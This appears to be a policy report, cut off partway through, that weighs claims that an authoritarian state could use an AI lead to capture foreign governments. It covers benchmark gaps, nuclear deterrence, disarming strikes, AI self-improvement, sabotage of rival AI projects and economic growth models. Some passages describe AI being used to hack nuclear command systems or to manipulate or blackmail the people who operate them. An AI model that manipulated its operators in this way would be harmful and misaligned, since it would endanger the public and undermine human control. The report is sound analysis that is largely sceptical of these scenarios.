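# Could an authoritarian state use AI to take control of other governments? The threat models and their evidence

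## What the threat models claim

Some AI company leaders, analysts and politicians argue that an authoritarian state with the strongest AI could overthrow or control other governments, perhaps on the way to dominating the world. In an authoritarian state, free elections cannot remove the rulers and independent courts cannot check them. The people making this argument nearly always have China in mind. In the United States, supporters of limits on chip sales to China rely on the argument, and so do people who think slowing the country's own AI development would be too dangerous.

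A threat model is an account of who could cause a harm, why, by what steps and with what means. The harm here is government capture, in which one state gains lasting control, by force or covertly, over who governs another state or what that state's government decides. Debates often confuse this with a state's use of AI to watch and silence its own citizens, which does them serious harm but does not capture another government.

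Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses skilled humans at such work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mainly advanced chips, that companies use to train and run such models. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If this happens, a small lead could widen without further effort, because the leader's AI would also be the best at AI research.

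### The claim in its strongest forms

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave one of the starkest versions of the threat in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. The people stand for copies of an AI system that can work alone for days or weeks at 10 to 100 times human speed. If one country's military controlled all of them and other countries had nothing equivalent, he finds it hard to see how those countries could defend themselves, and he compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. He also expects AI to free dictators from their dependence on human enforcers, who sometimes refuse orders. He thinks the two together could lead to a global totalitarian dictatorship.

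The comparison with mice assumes that nobody else has an equivalent. Amodei is describing a monopoly, or something close to one, rather than a narrow lead. He also warns readers not to take anything in the essay as certain or even likely.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was less cautious in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that authoritarians could use superintelligence "for world conquest, and to enforce total control internally". He thought a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a lead of only months might be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars at the time for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

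Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) intends to do with such power. He cites its record instead, and most of his examples are domestic: the camps for Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong and the censorship of text messages. The main examples that extend beyond the territory it governs are Taiwan and the wish for a China-centred world order.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), published in May, is much milder than the essay by Anthropic's chief executive. It describes two futures. In the one Anthropic wants, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models through mass querying, and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the one Anthropic fears, Chinese models trail by only a few months and Beijing spreads them quickly through its economy and army. Chinese military hackers gain further access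 to critical infrastructure in most countries. Cheap Chinese data centres give the CCP influence over a growing share of the world's markets, especially poorer ones, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI while automating repression.

In the second scenario, nobody overthrows a foreign government. The paper's introduction raises the possibility that Chinese firms overtake American ones, but in the scenario Anthropic develops, they remain slightly behind. The hacking comes closest to government capture, because a state that can disrupt another country's essential services has some leverage over its decisions in a crisis, although far less than it would need to choose who governs.

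Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors short of chips. Graylin argues more generally in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government money, are the loudest in claiming that the race's winner will gain a permanent advantage. Such interests are a reason to check the argument closely, but they do not show that it is wrong.

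### Three claims that travel together

The blogger Arjun Panickssery thinks that talk of an "AI race" with China hides several different fears. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, separates them like this:

- Government capture: China will overthrow and control the US government, maybe as part of dominating the whole world.
- Defeat in a cold war: China will become richer and more prestigious, and much of the world will adopt its institutions and culture, as many countries now adopt American ones.
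- Protection from conquest: China will fortify its own regime so that nobody can overthrow it, whereas an American win would let the United States replace that regime with one it prefers.

Many well-known statements fit more than one of these threat models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned of a future in which hostile states "use AI to cement and expand their power". Cementing power means entrenching a regime at home, but expanding it could mean anything from winning customers to conquering neighbours. The investor Marc Andreessen fears that the American way of life will be "displaced by the much darker Chinese vision", which could describe an occupation or a loss of prestige. Senator Ted Cruz says that if China wins, a communist state would use AI for "global surveillance and control". This is closer to government capture because China itself would exercise the control abroad,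 but his words could also describe control over what people in other countries say and read.

Panickssery reports that readers usually take such lines as predictions of government capture, and he thinks that prediction is unfounded, mainly because of how China has behaved abroad. His classification is useful but not always fair. He puts Amodei in the category of protection from conquest because of a passage about autocracies becoming almost impossible to reform or overthrow, but the next paragraph of the essay begins with countries using an AI lead to gain power over other countries, which is government capture. The category also implies that an unshakeable Chinese regime is a problem only for foreigners who want to overthrow it, whereas Amodei says the most likely victims are the Chinese people themselves.

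Still, the distinction matters because evidence for one of these fears often doesn't support another. Face-recognition cameras in Xinjiang are strong evidence that the CCP will use AI to entrench itself, but very weak evidence that it could install a government in Manila, let alone Washington. Rising sales of Chinese models are relevant to wealth and prestige, but they are relevant to government capture only if the seller can use a customer's dependence to control its decisions.

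From here on, this report examines the claim of government capture, with any country as a possible target. Panickssery's version concerns the United States, which is about the hardest target there is. A small state with weak institutions and no nuclear weapons is a much easier target, so an argument that fails for the United States may still hold there.

### What has to be true

Government capture by means of AI needs five things to hold together.

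1. The state gets a large AI lead. Scores on standard tests, chip production and the size of data centres bear on this directly, and it is the premise with the most published numbers.
2. The lead converts into military, economic, cyber or political power. The evidence here is a mixture: strategic argument, models of economic growth, experiments on whether AI changes people's minds, and records of what state hackers and propagandists have already done with it. Such records can show that a method works on a small scale today. They cannot show what a far stronger system would achieve.
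3. The state wants to use that power against foreign governments. Official documents, leaders' speeches and past conduct are what there is to go on.
4. The target cannot resist. This turns on nuclear deterrence, on allies and on the target's own AI. Operations that failed are worth as much here as operations that worked, though governments and companies have their own reasons for publicising one or the other.
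5. Control lasts. States have overthrown foreign governments many times, and historians and political scientists have studied what came afterwards. The open question is whether AI would change the odds that earlier conquerors faced.

All five premises must hold, so moderate doubts about each one compound. If each premise had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent. That figure is only an illustration, and it can mislead because the premises are closely linked. A monopoly on superintelligence would make conversion very likely and resistance nearly hopeless, while a chatbot that scores a few points higher would not have either effect.

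A state's motive also depends partly on the size of its lead. Amodei says he worries about whoever has the most access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression. None of those criteria concerns what a government has done to other governments. Applying them to foreign takeover also requires a belief about how states behave once they can do as they like, and Panickssery himself makes the best case for that belief. He writes that a European in 1895 could have dismissed American industrialisation because the United States had almost no army and had barely left its own continent. Soon afterwards, that European might have found Americans dismantling his empire. On this view, China is restrained because it lacks the means to act otherwise, and would stop being restrained if it gained them. One commenter on the essay went further, arguing that China would obviously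 take over the world if it alone had superintelligence and could do so easily and with almost no downside.

Panickssery accepts that this has to rest on a general view of human nature and government. No Chinese government document could settle it. But the commenter's conditions are extreme, so the argument again depends on how large a lead any authoritarian state has or could get.

### Who leads now

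Every model at the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The data run to the end of 2025.

Most later estimates of the time lag are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. In late 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave an estimate of six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gave six and a half. The estimates may agree partly because they share data, since Epoch's index is the usual measure.

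Others have estimated a much smaller gap. Graylin wrote in 2026 that it had shrunk from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. Then in July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and for a few days the American lead seemed to many people to be gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a web page that users see. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) cited analysts who thought the gap could narrow to weeks. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

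On a broad ranking, K3 came in behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. K3 was released not long after the last American model it surpassed. But the gap will always look small on the day of a big Chinese release, and it grows again with the next American one. Hacking ability matters more for government capture than web design does, and Chinese models stay consistently below American ones in CAISI's trend lines for cyber skills, as described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's own position on those trend lines is uncertain, because CAISI had to estimate it from a single test of 41 tasks.

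Percentage gaps swing even more. On 5 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3 percent behind on the LiveBench benchmark, with 81.1 points against 83.4. Within about two months, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* listed the leading Chinese model at 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading American one at 65. The wider gap reflects differences between the two tests, a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method, and a stronger model from Anthropic, rather than a collapse in Chinese AI. Neither gap can be converted into the number of months by which China trails.

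Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cause further confusion. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have lagged the best closed models by four months on average. Writers often quote that figure as China's lag behind the United States because most of the famous open-weight models are Chinese. But the figure compares open and closed models from any country, and some Chinese companies now keep their best models closed. Tom's Hardware makes this mistake when it uses an estimate of three to six months for open-weight models as the starting point for a Chinese lag that could reach nine months.

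The American advantage in compute is far larger. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total processing performance of chips made by Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese laboratories have more compute than those percentages suggest because they also smuggle American chips and rent them in foreign data centres. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's total AI computing power.

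China has a sixteenth of the United States' compute but is only six months behind in AI. ChinaTalk attributes this to Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models, reusing methods that American laboratories have already proven, and picking up ideas that leak. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. This is important for the first premise of government capture, because such help can let a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

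China would need another route to get ahead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner proposed that it could outbuild the United States and steal the key algorithms, or steal a finished model. He expected electricity to limit the largest projects more than chips would, and China is very good at building power stations. That expectation has held up poorly so far. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a lack of advanced chips and memory still limits China, and that spare electricity cannot replace them. Theft remains possible, and no benchmark can rule it out.

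The United States could also slow down. Amodei, in a later essay that Qian quotes, warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the CCP will pull ahead. ChinaTalk doubts that this would happen under the restrictions it considers most likely. Chinese laboratories would have less to copy if American ones slowed down, so the restrictions would probably shrink the American lead without eliminating it.

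Russia, Iran and North Korea could not build an AI lead of their own in the near future. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing frontier AI, and Amodei says that North Korea has no significant AI industry. All three can download open-weight models. These lag closed models by four months, so the three states wait roughly that long for near-frontier capability, provided they have the chips to run it. Aschenbrenner adds that North Korea or Iran might steal a superintelligent model from a laboratory with poor security. That would make them dangerous, but it would at best bring them level with the model's owner.

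## Arguments that an AI lead would bring military supremacy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the feared outcome its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to permit complete world domination. A state that could only win a war over an island or a border province would not have this advantage.

The argument that AI could give a state such a lead has four steps:

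1. The state builds AI that can do the work of first-rate scientists and engineers, and it runs millions of copies.
2. Some of the copies design weapons and others design better AI.
3. The better AI does both jobs faster, so the lead widens in weapons as well as in AI.
4. Rival armed forces become obsolete. The state conquers its rivals, or shows them that it could, and they give in.

In *2028*, Anthropic relies on the third step. It expects advanced AI to shorten research cycles in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a widening lead in military technology generally. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that a country with 100 million AI geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He compares such a country to an army of Second World War Marines,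 and says that a country without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen.

Amodei's comparison with the Marines is an analogy, as is his earlier one about humans and mice. He does not estimate how much a year of AI progress adds to an army's strength, and no country has yet fought a war from which anyone could work that out. The Marines also already had their rifles, ships and ammunition, whereas a state whose AI is three years ahead has better designs but still has to build the weapons. China is behind at present, so for now the United States would be in the Marines' position.

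In his January essay, Amodei names four tools that he thinks a state could use to seize power. Fully autonomous weapons are the most obviously military. He thinks millions or billions of armed drones, with powerful AI on board and a still more powerful AI coordinating them, could defeat any army in the world and also follow all of the state's own citizens around. With AI surveillance, a government could break into computer systems anywhere, read the world's electronic communications and list the people who disagree with it, including those who have never said so openly. AI propaganda would work through personal assistants that get to know someone over months or years, and Amodei thinks it could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most. The fourth tool is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that would help rulers best use the other three.

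Amodei presents surveillance and propaganda mainly as ways for a state to control its own people. Only the drones and the strategic advice are plainly useful for defeating another country, and the best-known objection to the argument concerns that use.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and anyone who tries to conquer one of them risks losing cities. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, and argues that even a state with no AGI would be dangerous to invade if it could destroy some of the invader's cities, however good the invader's drones were.

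Whether an AI lead would bring military supremacy over a nuclear-armed state depends on that state's second-strike capability, which is its ability to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons that survived it. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* whether AI could take that ability away, and they discussed the details in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. When both sides have nuclear weapons, the side with more resolve tends to prevail, even if it is poorer and weaker. A nuclear threat is most believable when a state's territory or the survival of its regime is at stake, and government capture threatens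 the regime by definition.

So an attacker would have to disarm its target first. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return. To do that, a state would have to find and destroy the weapons, block orders to fire them, and shoot down any missiles launched in retaliation.

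**Finding submarines** is the hardest task, and it matters most in an attack on the United States or its nuclear-armed allies. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels through it, but the ocean distorts the sound and adds noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles.

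AI could help find submarines by combining signals too faint to be useful separately, such as sonar readings, the small magnetic disturbance caused by a steel hull, and the surface wake that satellite radar can sometimes detect. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds that satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would then have to follow it.

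Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. Most underwater drones can't operate for long, and a network that covered the whole ocean would need sensors in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A navy can also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

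Geography also favours the Americans. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisier and partly because they had to pass through narrow gaps, such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Even so, it was never good enough to catch them all at once. American submarines sail straight out into the Atlantic and the Pacific, so China would face a harder task than the one the United States failed at.

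But a 20-year forecast depends on assumptions about the speed of research. If AI made undersea sensing research ten times as fast, 20 years of progress would take two years, while navies need decades to replace their submarines.

**Finding mobile launchers.** Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges and netting. The United States, Britain and France have none, so the ability to find these trucks matters far more for an American attack on China than for a Chinese attack on America. The search suits AI well because satellites and aircraft already collect more images than human analysts can look at. Software that narrows down where the trucks might be also reduces the area an attacker has to bombard. The defender can respond cheaply with more netting, decoy trucks and faster driving, none of which requires good AI.

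Better AI could also help the hiders in more sophisticated ways, such as deception. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may turn out to be a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, likewise says the American military should look to use AI for deception, among other purposes.

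**Cutting off nuclear orders.** The American system for warning of a nuclear attack and passing on orders consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and communication links. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and AI would not change that. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible form of attack and the hardest to assess. The networks are probably among a state's best protected. Hackers would have to stay inside them undetected for a long time, and they could never test their malware on the actual networks, because a test would look like the start of a nuclear attack.

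Even a strike that killed a country's leaders might not prevent nuclear retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if he concludes that the country has been destroyed, and it may contain an order to fire. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

**AI could help stop the missiles that are left** by improving how defences track them and tell warheads from decoys. Defences have less than 30 minutes to do this, the objects move at 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys are cheap. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Better missile defence would not stop a bomb that arrived some other way, and Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered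 torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and thinks a desperate state could bring in small nuclear devices the same way.

An attacker would have to do nearly all of this within minutes, without a rehearsal. One missed submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Fearon thinks a disarming strike differs in this way from the tasks AI does well. An AI system that runs air traffic control can learn from millions of flights, but a disarming strike happens once, and any simulation of it is only as good as the attacker's guesses about what the defender has hidden. Lalwani asks how a president would react if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A president who acted on that report could lose most of his country if it was wrong.

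### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale has the most developed argument on the other side. He thinks these tasks have always been physically possible but too expensive. The key figure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses money on every exchange. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defence would spend only a tenth as much as the attacker. The state with the better AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space and enough satellites to watch the whole ocean.

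Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, but in his example the interceptor becomes 100 times cheaper. A tenfold cut would lower the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the missile's owner could still add decoys.

Even the tenfold cut looks ambitious. Pimpale uses the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending AI could replace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent, and sales and administration take 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall to about a third to a half of their current level. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from making the hardware more cheaply. Pimpale replies that parts can be heavily overpriced. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing,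 can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. That makes sense if the rival has no comparable AI, but a rival six months behind would soon be building cheaper missiles too.

Pimpale's examples are mostly American, too. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028 and is working on space-based interceptors under the name Golden Dome. If a large AI lead made a disarming strike affordable, the United States would be better placed than China to exploit it. These examples give China a reason to fear the American lead, but they are weak evidence that China could disarm the United States.

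Even an imperfect strike could be dangerous. Most academic specialists think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. But American policy has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that being able to limit damage makes threats more credible. A ruler who thought the same way might gamble on an imperfect strike, or use the possibility of one to extract concessions.

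Fear of such a strike could also do harm well before anyone could carry one out. RAND warned in 2018 that even a modest improvement in tracking enemy missiles could undermine a state's sense of security and make crises less stable (Government Executive, 2018). Shanahan makes a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* about AI that could reliably find submarines. A nervous state might build more warheads or let junior officers launch them. That would make accidental nuclear war more likely, but it would not give anyone control of a foreign government.

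On this evidence, a lead of several months would probably not let any state disarm a major nuclear power. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less sure this would hold in a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. They think it depends on whether a state can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals can see a shipyard or a fleet of new satellites and respond, but they may never notice that the state's software has become much better at interpreting existing images.

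### Amodei's replies

Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a state with a lead in AI. Powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or blind the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that nuclear-armed democracies should strengthen their defences, but says nobody can know in advance which defences would work against such a system. He accepts that deterrence may hold, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on it.

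Fearon calls one kind of argument about AGI "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. For example, someone argues that AI might hack the nuclear command system. When told that the defender could disconnect the system from every outside network, they reply that AI might brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to that, but adds that a world with such an AI would have worse problems than the safety of its nuclear weapons. If we assume AI can do anything that physics allows, no defence can be good enough. Racing to build it makes little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

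Fearon suggests some limits on what AI can do. It cannot beat the laws of physics. If a general privately tosses a coin to decide which way to attack, AI cannot predict the direction, at least until he gives the order. It also cannot reliably forecast a single event, such as the course of a war, that depends on countless interactions it cannot observe. Fearon acknowledges that these limits are loose, but at least two of them apply to a disarming strike.

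The political scientist Jon Lindsay is much more critical. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he complains that writers on AGI credit it with opposite effects. His main example is a book in which Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie predict both that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence and that machines will kill with hardly any uncertainty. Both could be true of different armies at different times, so the contradiction is weaker than Lindsay suggests. He puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, because he thinks computers do not care about anything and military judgement requires someone who does. That may be a good reason to keep human generals, but drones can win battles without caring about the war.

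Amodei gives two reasons nuclear weapons might not protect a country, even from an attacker that can't defeat them. One is that the attacker might bet that the defender won't use them. An attack by a drone swarm could be worse than an ordinary invasion but not as bad as a nuclear attack, so a government might hesitate to start a nuclear war over it even while losing its country. Cold War strategists had a similar worry about "salami tactics", in which an aggressor takes a little at a time and no single gain is worth a nuclear war.

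In the other, Amodei suggests that a state might take over countries without invading them, using only surveillance and propaganda, so that there would never be a clear moment when everyone could see what was happening and a nuclear response would be appropriate. This is his best reply, because it would make submarines and interceptors irrelevant. But the claim is now political rather than military, and it requires AI that can change what foreign populations believe, or control the people who govern them, to an extent that no propaganda or spy agency has managed. His two present-day examples of AI's psychological power, "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends", both involve individuals who chose to spend a great deal of time with a chatbot.

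Winter-Levy is sceptical of non-military coercion. States have tried economic sanctions, hacking and information campaigns against nuclear-armed opponents, with poor results. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and still cannot make it do much against its will. But North Korea is an extreme case, because it has few foreign links to cut and outsiders can hardly reach its population. Foreign propagandists have far more opportunities in an open society with free elections.

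Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Some can rely on an ally that has them, if they believe the ally would risk its own cities for them. The rest can rely only on their own forces, friendly states and the attacker's reluctance to use force. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a strong objection to the claim that an AI-armed state could conquer the whole world, but a much weaker one to the claim that it could control a neighbour.

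### Weeks or decades?

The argument also depends on how quickly a state can put new AI to military use. Anthropic says that when a new model is better at autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the regime that controls it can field the improvement "in weeks, not years".

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who has studied how more than ten general-purpose technologies spread, thinks history counts against the claim that an AI lead would bring military supremacy. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points to electricity, which took decades to change armies. Its main effects came through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. To benefit, armies had to reorganise around the technology, which was harder than buying the machines. Ding also traces Anthropic's reference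 to "weeks" to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has become that short. He says people have overhyped the role of AI in drones even there, in a country fighting for its survival.

Ding adds that China is worse than the United States at spreading technology once it has it. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies such as Alibaba. He also finds that China's civilian and military industries share technology, facilities and staff much less efficiently than their American counterparts, despite China's policy of fusing the two. Amodei argued in 2025 that China could put more talent and money into military AI than the United States even if their models were equally good. If Ding is right, China's military would lag behind America's in that situation.

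The estimates of "weeks" and "decades" partly concern different capabilities. An army that wants millions of autonomous drones needs factories, supply lines, new tactics and officers who understand them, so Ding's estimate of decades is a sensible starting point. Finding flaws in software needs almost none of this. Anthropic reports that with its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with sole access to the same model could have started finding flaws just as quickly. "Weeks" may therefore be right for hacking but far too short for conquest. Defenders also benefited in the Firefox case, and Ding reads the project as evidence that many of the browser's systems were already fairly secure.

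Slow adoption can also help an attacker. If armies take years to absorb AI, the defender's army will be slow too, and a disciplined attacker might need to modernise just one small part of its forces. But slow adoption mainly gives a follower time to catch up with the technology before the leader has made full use of it.

The usual counter-reply is that past technologies, such as the electric motor, did not design better versions of themselves. One admirer of Ding's book objects that his essay hardly considers that AI might improve enormously in a short time. Ding concedes that recursive self-improvement could make AI different. He then describes an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI-written code, and their job changed from programming to designing the conditions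 in which AI agents could program. Ding asks how long an entire army would need to make a similar change. But the experiment succeeded, and AI companies can use AI to build better AI without waiting for the army to adapt.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies say that AI is already speeding up their development of new AI, at least a little. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already substantially accelerating Anthropic's work on its next systems, and that the current generation might build the next one by itself within one or two years. In June, he wrote that AI models did most of the coding at major AI companies. He also cited *When AI Builds Itself*, a release of Anthropic's internal data, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025.

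That is a huge change in how one company works, but the share of code does not measure how fast research goes. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the researcher works twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90 percent of the researcher's work, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Lindsay calls taking humans out of the process entirely "a big if". The figures also come from a company that has based its policy proposals on the prospect of rapid self-improvement.

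Computing power also limits how quickly AI could improve itself. Anthropic argues that better algorithms cannot substitute for compute, because finding them takes many experiments, which require many chips. Copies of an AI researcher would have to share the same machines, which makes a sudden jump in capability less likely. It also means that whoever has the most chips should gain the most from self-improvement, and for now that is the United States by a wide margin.

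So the evidence supports the first part of step three in the argument for military supremacy, that AI helps to build better AI. It has not shown that this process compounds enough to turn a lead of months into one of years. If it did, the company that pulled ahead would, on current standings, be American. China would benefit only if it overtook American companies before their lead became too large to close. Amodei's case for chip controls rests on this reasoning, though he concedes that controls could hold China back for only a few years, until it made its own chips.

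### Sabotaging the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival approaching dominance. Since every major power can expect this, none can safely bid for dominance. The three call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and Perry World House describes it as their way for the great powers to avoid dangerous instability. If they are right, an authoritarian state with a growing lead, like the United States in the same position, would lose that lead before it became decisive.

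A lagging state has the means to hinder the leader's AI development. Pimpale lists disrupting the leader's supply chain, corrupting its training data, sabotaging the training itself and, at the extreme, attacking researchers or data centres, which a state could bomb without a frontier model of its own.

The main weakness of the scheme is that a state has to know when to act. A bid for AI dominance would be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, because nobody has agreed on what one looks like and most of it would happen inside ordinary data centres. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, doubts that outward signs alone could show whether computing power was serving civilian or military purposes. A state that acted on a false alarm might start a war over a civilian system. Waiting for proof might leave it too late to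 act, because, as Pimpale points out, sabotage is no use once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable system and kept a copy.

Sabotage can also be hard to attribute. Karl Mueller of RAND notes in the same collection that a missile attack would be obvious, but that a hack or an assassination might never be traced. Covert sabotage is therefore hard to deter by threatening punishment, which makes it more tempting. The difficulty of tracing attacks could also convince a state that it was attacked when its training run had failed by accident.

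Experts disagree about whether a slower race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when no one knows how close anyone else is to advanced AI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments careless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends an approach that doesn't depend on either view being right. The United States would prepare for advanced AI whoever builds it first, by making its own AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter its adversaries' military AI.

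## Economic models of a lead that becomes dominance

An AI lead could also bring dominance through economic growth. A country that produced nearly all of the world's output could outspend every rival on weapons, aid and bribes, and it could reach that share without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that this might be possible, but calls his conclusions speculative.

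### Growth that speeds up

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and at equal growth rates it would still be about eight times as large in a century.

AGI could change this by making labour something that a country can manufacture. A country could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, the extra workers would produce more output, and that output would pay for still more workers. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

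Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate is always k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1, the leader begins by growing at 2 percent a year and the follower at 1 percent:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
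|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

In year 50 the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it has to stop being true before then.

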